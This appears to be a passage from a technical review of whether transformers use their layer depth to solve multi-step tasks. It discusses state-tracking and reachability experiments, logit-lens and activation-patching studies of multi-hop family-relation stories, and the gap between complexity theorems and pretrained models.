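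Feedback during training may matter here too. The best of Liu and colleagues' two-layer networks learned parity over 100 symbols almost perfectly, but the task required the networks to output the running parity after every symbol, so they received feedback at each step.

The only other state-tracking task was nested brackets, where the network had to list, at each position, which symbols could legally come next. In the first experiment, the networks solved this at every size when the nesting was at most four deep, but only up to 64 pairs of brackets when the nesting had no limit.

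With one type of bracket and no limit, a single layer should be enough in theory. Every string in the experiment was correctly nested, so the network only needed to compare the number of opening and closing brackets so far. In the second experiment, only one of the 27 combinations, a four-layer network, generalized to 256 pairs, and it did so in one of its five runs. The networks with two or eight layers failed, so having enough depth did not decide the outcome.

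The comparison can't distinguish TC⁰ from MPC because the two make identical predictions on all 19 tasks. Their predictions would differ on S5, which is easy for MPC but hard for TC⁰ (if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ), so the lack of tasks on permutation groups such as S5 and A5 is an important omission.

### Reachability on eight nodes

Reachability is hard under all six theories that cover it, in both directed and undirected graphs, and the networks failed at every size. This agreement is weaker support for the theorems about depth than it looks, because those theorems are about what happens as graphs grow and don't explain failure on the smallest graphs, which had only eight nodes and eight edges. No path in such a graph has more than seven edges, so doubling would cover it in three rounds, and a vector of width 256 could store the whole graph.

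When trained only on final answers, the same networks couldn't learn to detect a single edge, which is the simplest case of reachability. They probably failed at reading the graph, before the length of the path mattered. The two-layer networks of Ye and colleagues did learn to trace paths, but they had much more help, because each token listed all of a node's neighbours and training covered the answer for every pair of nodes.

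### Language models answering directly

As the inputs grew, the five language models stayed reliable on only two tasks: checking whether all bits in a string are 1 (or any bit is), and checking whether a graph has a given edge. They failed at majority and at looking up the symbol at a given position. The much shallower four-layer networks learned both of these tasks, so the failures can't be due to a lack of layers. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that possible causes include tokenization and training data.

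With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128, now including parity, reachability and three hops. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks. Theory would lead us to expect this improvement, because each token a model writes gives it another pass through all its layers. But the result doesn't show how many layers the model would need to answer directly.

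### When the answer forms

Researchers can't easily vary the depth of a pretrained model, but they can look at what happens in each of its layers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) does this with short family stories of 2 to 10 hops. In a two-hop story, for example, Ann has a son called Ben, and Ben has a sister called Cara. The last sentence is "Therefore, Cara is Ann's", and the correct next word is "daughter". Each of the 14 possible answers is a single token, so the model has to work out the answer in one forward pass.

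The tests covered GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with 12 to 48 layers and up to 14 billion parameters, and measured depth use in two ways.

The "logit lens" applies the model's output step to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. Repeating this at each layer gives a prediction for each one. In all the models, family words became likely predictions about two thirds of the way through the layers.

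In four of the largest models, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers earlier than accuracy on long ones. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length and stayed low.

Depth does not seem to explain this difference between models. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 both have 28 layers, but Curth and colleagues list only the larger one as showing the pattern. GPT-2 XL, the deepest model in the study with 48 layers, is not on their list either. The pattern may instead depend on how well a model can do the task.

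They also used activation patching, changing one relation in each story, for example from "brother" to "father". If copying back the original vector at the changed word restores the original answer, later positions haven't yet picked up the information they need from that word, or they still read it from there. If copying back the original vector at the final token restores the answer, the information has already reached that token.

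In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also began to reach the final token earlier. Curth and colleagues interpret this as models using more of their layers to combine information when the chain is longer.

This is hard to interpret as the model following a chain, because every relation in the main patching stories was originally "brother" or "sister". Changing one to a parent, uncle or aunt makes the answer "uncle" or "aunt" however many siblings come before or after it, so a model could get the answer by checking for a single odd word and the gender of the last person. When Curth and colleagues repeated the test on more varied stories, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final token earlier.

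All these models should also have more than enough layers for ten hops. Since a small set of words covers the possible relations, a network can combine neighbouring relations in pairs, as it can with the symbols of an automaton. Ten relations then take four rounds, and the shallowest models have 12 layers. Many hops don't need a round, because adding a sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged.

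### After training on the stories

Curth and colleagues also trained the GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. One was full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The other was LoRA, which trains small additions to the attention weights and leaves everything else fixed. With either method, the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on.

After full fine-tuning, the correct answer appeared at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models, but after LoRA fine-tuning it appeared at about the same layer for every length. Patching showed that models trained either way used more layers to combine information in longer stories, starting earlier and finishing later. The fully fine-tuned models used more of their depth for this.

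However, only the LoRA models could handle stories of 11 to 15 hops. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models may already have used all their depth on the training lengths, leaving none for longer stories. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since training could change all of these models' weights to fit 1,000 examples, each used 20 times.

Full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' general language ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL, it rose from 14.2 to over 1,000 after full fine-tuning, but only to 14.5 after LoRA. If a model must still predict ordinary text, its early layers may not be available for family relations. So the same network can use very different numbers of layers for the same task, depending on how it was trained.

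### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that models use more depth for harder questions. They studied mostly Llama 3.1 70B and repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models.

In one study, researchers skipped one layer at a time while the model read maths problems, and measured how much this changed the computations in later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects. Skipping one in the second half hardly changed the processing of later tokens, although it did change the prediction of the next word. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next word and doesn't compute results for other layers to build on.

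To compare easy and hard questions, they defined a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$. In a three-layer network with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is about 1.7. If the effects are 1, 2 and 3, it is about 2.3. A model that needs later layers for harder questions should therefore have a higher score on them. But the score stayed flat as the number of hops rose in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions about facts, and as the difficulty rose in MATH, a set of maths problems.

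A flat score is weaker evidence than it may seem. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 random examples per level, and if a model is guessing on the harder ones, we shouldn't expect it to use more layers. The score also counts only effects on later tokens. In the network that Yao and colleagues trained on multi-hop questions, all the lookups took place at the last position before the answer. Computation there mostly affects the prediction of the next word, so the score could largely miss it.

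They also tested the model on individual questions by erasing the information at one token, one layer at a time. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle of the network. If the model had done the calculation one step at a time, the numbers for later steps should have mattered until deeper layers. The results for a two-hop question were less clear.

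Not every model behaved this way. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters used all its layers, and began to combine information from different tokens only around layer 40. Csordás and colleagues found that models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, though they examined only four examples by hand. When they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on arithmetic, its use of depth barely changed. Curth and colleagues saw larger changes with full fine-tuning, but on smaller models and with a learning rate ten times as high.

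The two studies' results disagree less than their conclusions do. Curth and colleagues also found that later layers change the vectors less in most pretrained models. They found differences of a few layers between short and long stories, which a score averaged over many tokens and loosely defined levels of difficulty could easily miss.

### Layers used and layers required

These methods can show which layers a particular model uses for a task, but not that a shallower model would fail. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a much smaller and shallower one. Each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the other model, so the larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers. If so, the task requires fewer layers than the larger model uses.

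Removing layers from a trained model is a more direct test, but it has a similar weakness. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov et al. in which removing half of a model's layers hardly affected its score on a general knowledge test but made it worse at maths. This shows that the trained model relied on those layers for maths, but a model trained with half as many layers might have learned to do without them.

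Nor do idle layers contradict the theorems, since these models may simply have far more layers than the tasks require.

None of these three studies tested whether a pretrained model begins to fail where a theorem predicts, and the existing theorems would make such a test very difficult. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the conditional bound for k-hop could apply only beyond 9,216 hops. The hard strings in the proof would then be over 382 million symbols long, but the model can read only 1,024 tokens at a time.

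The theorems that give an exact number of layers don't apply to pretrained models either. Most assume a network without position encodings or without feed-forward sublayers. The composition theorem of Chen and colleagues covers ordinary causal transformers, but only on prompts far too long to use in practice.
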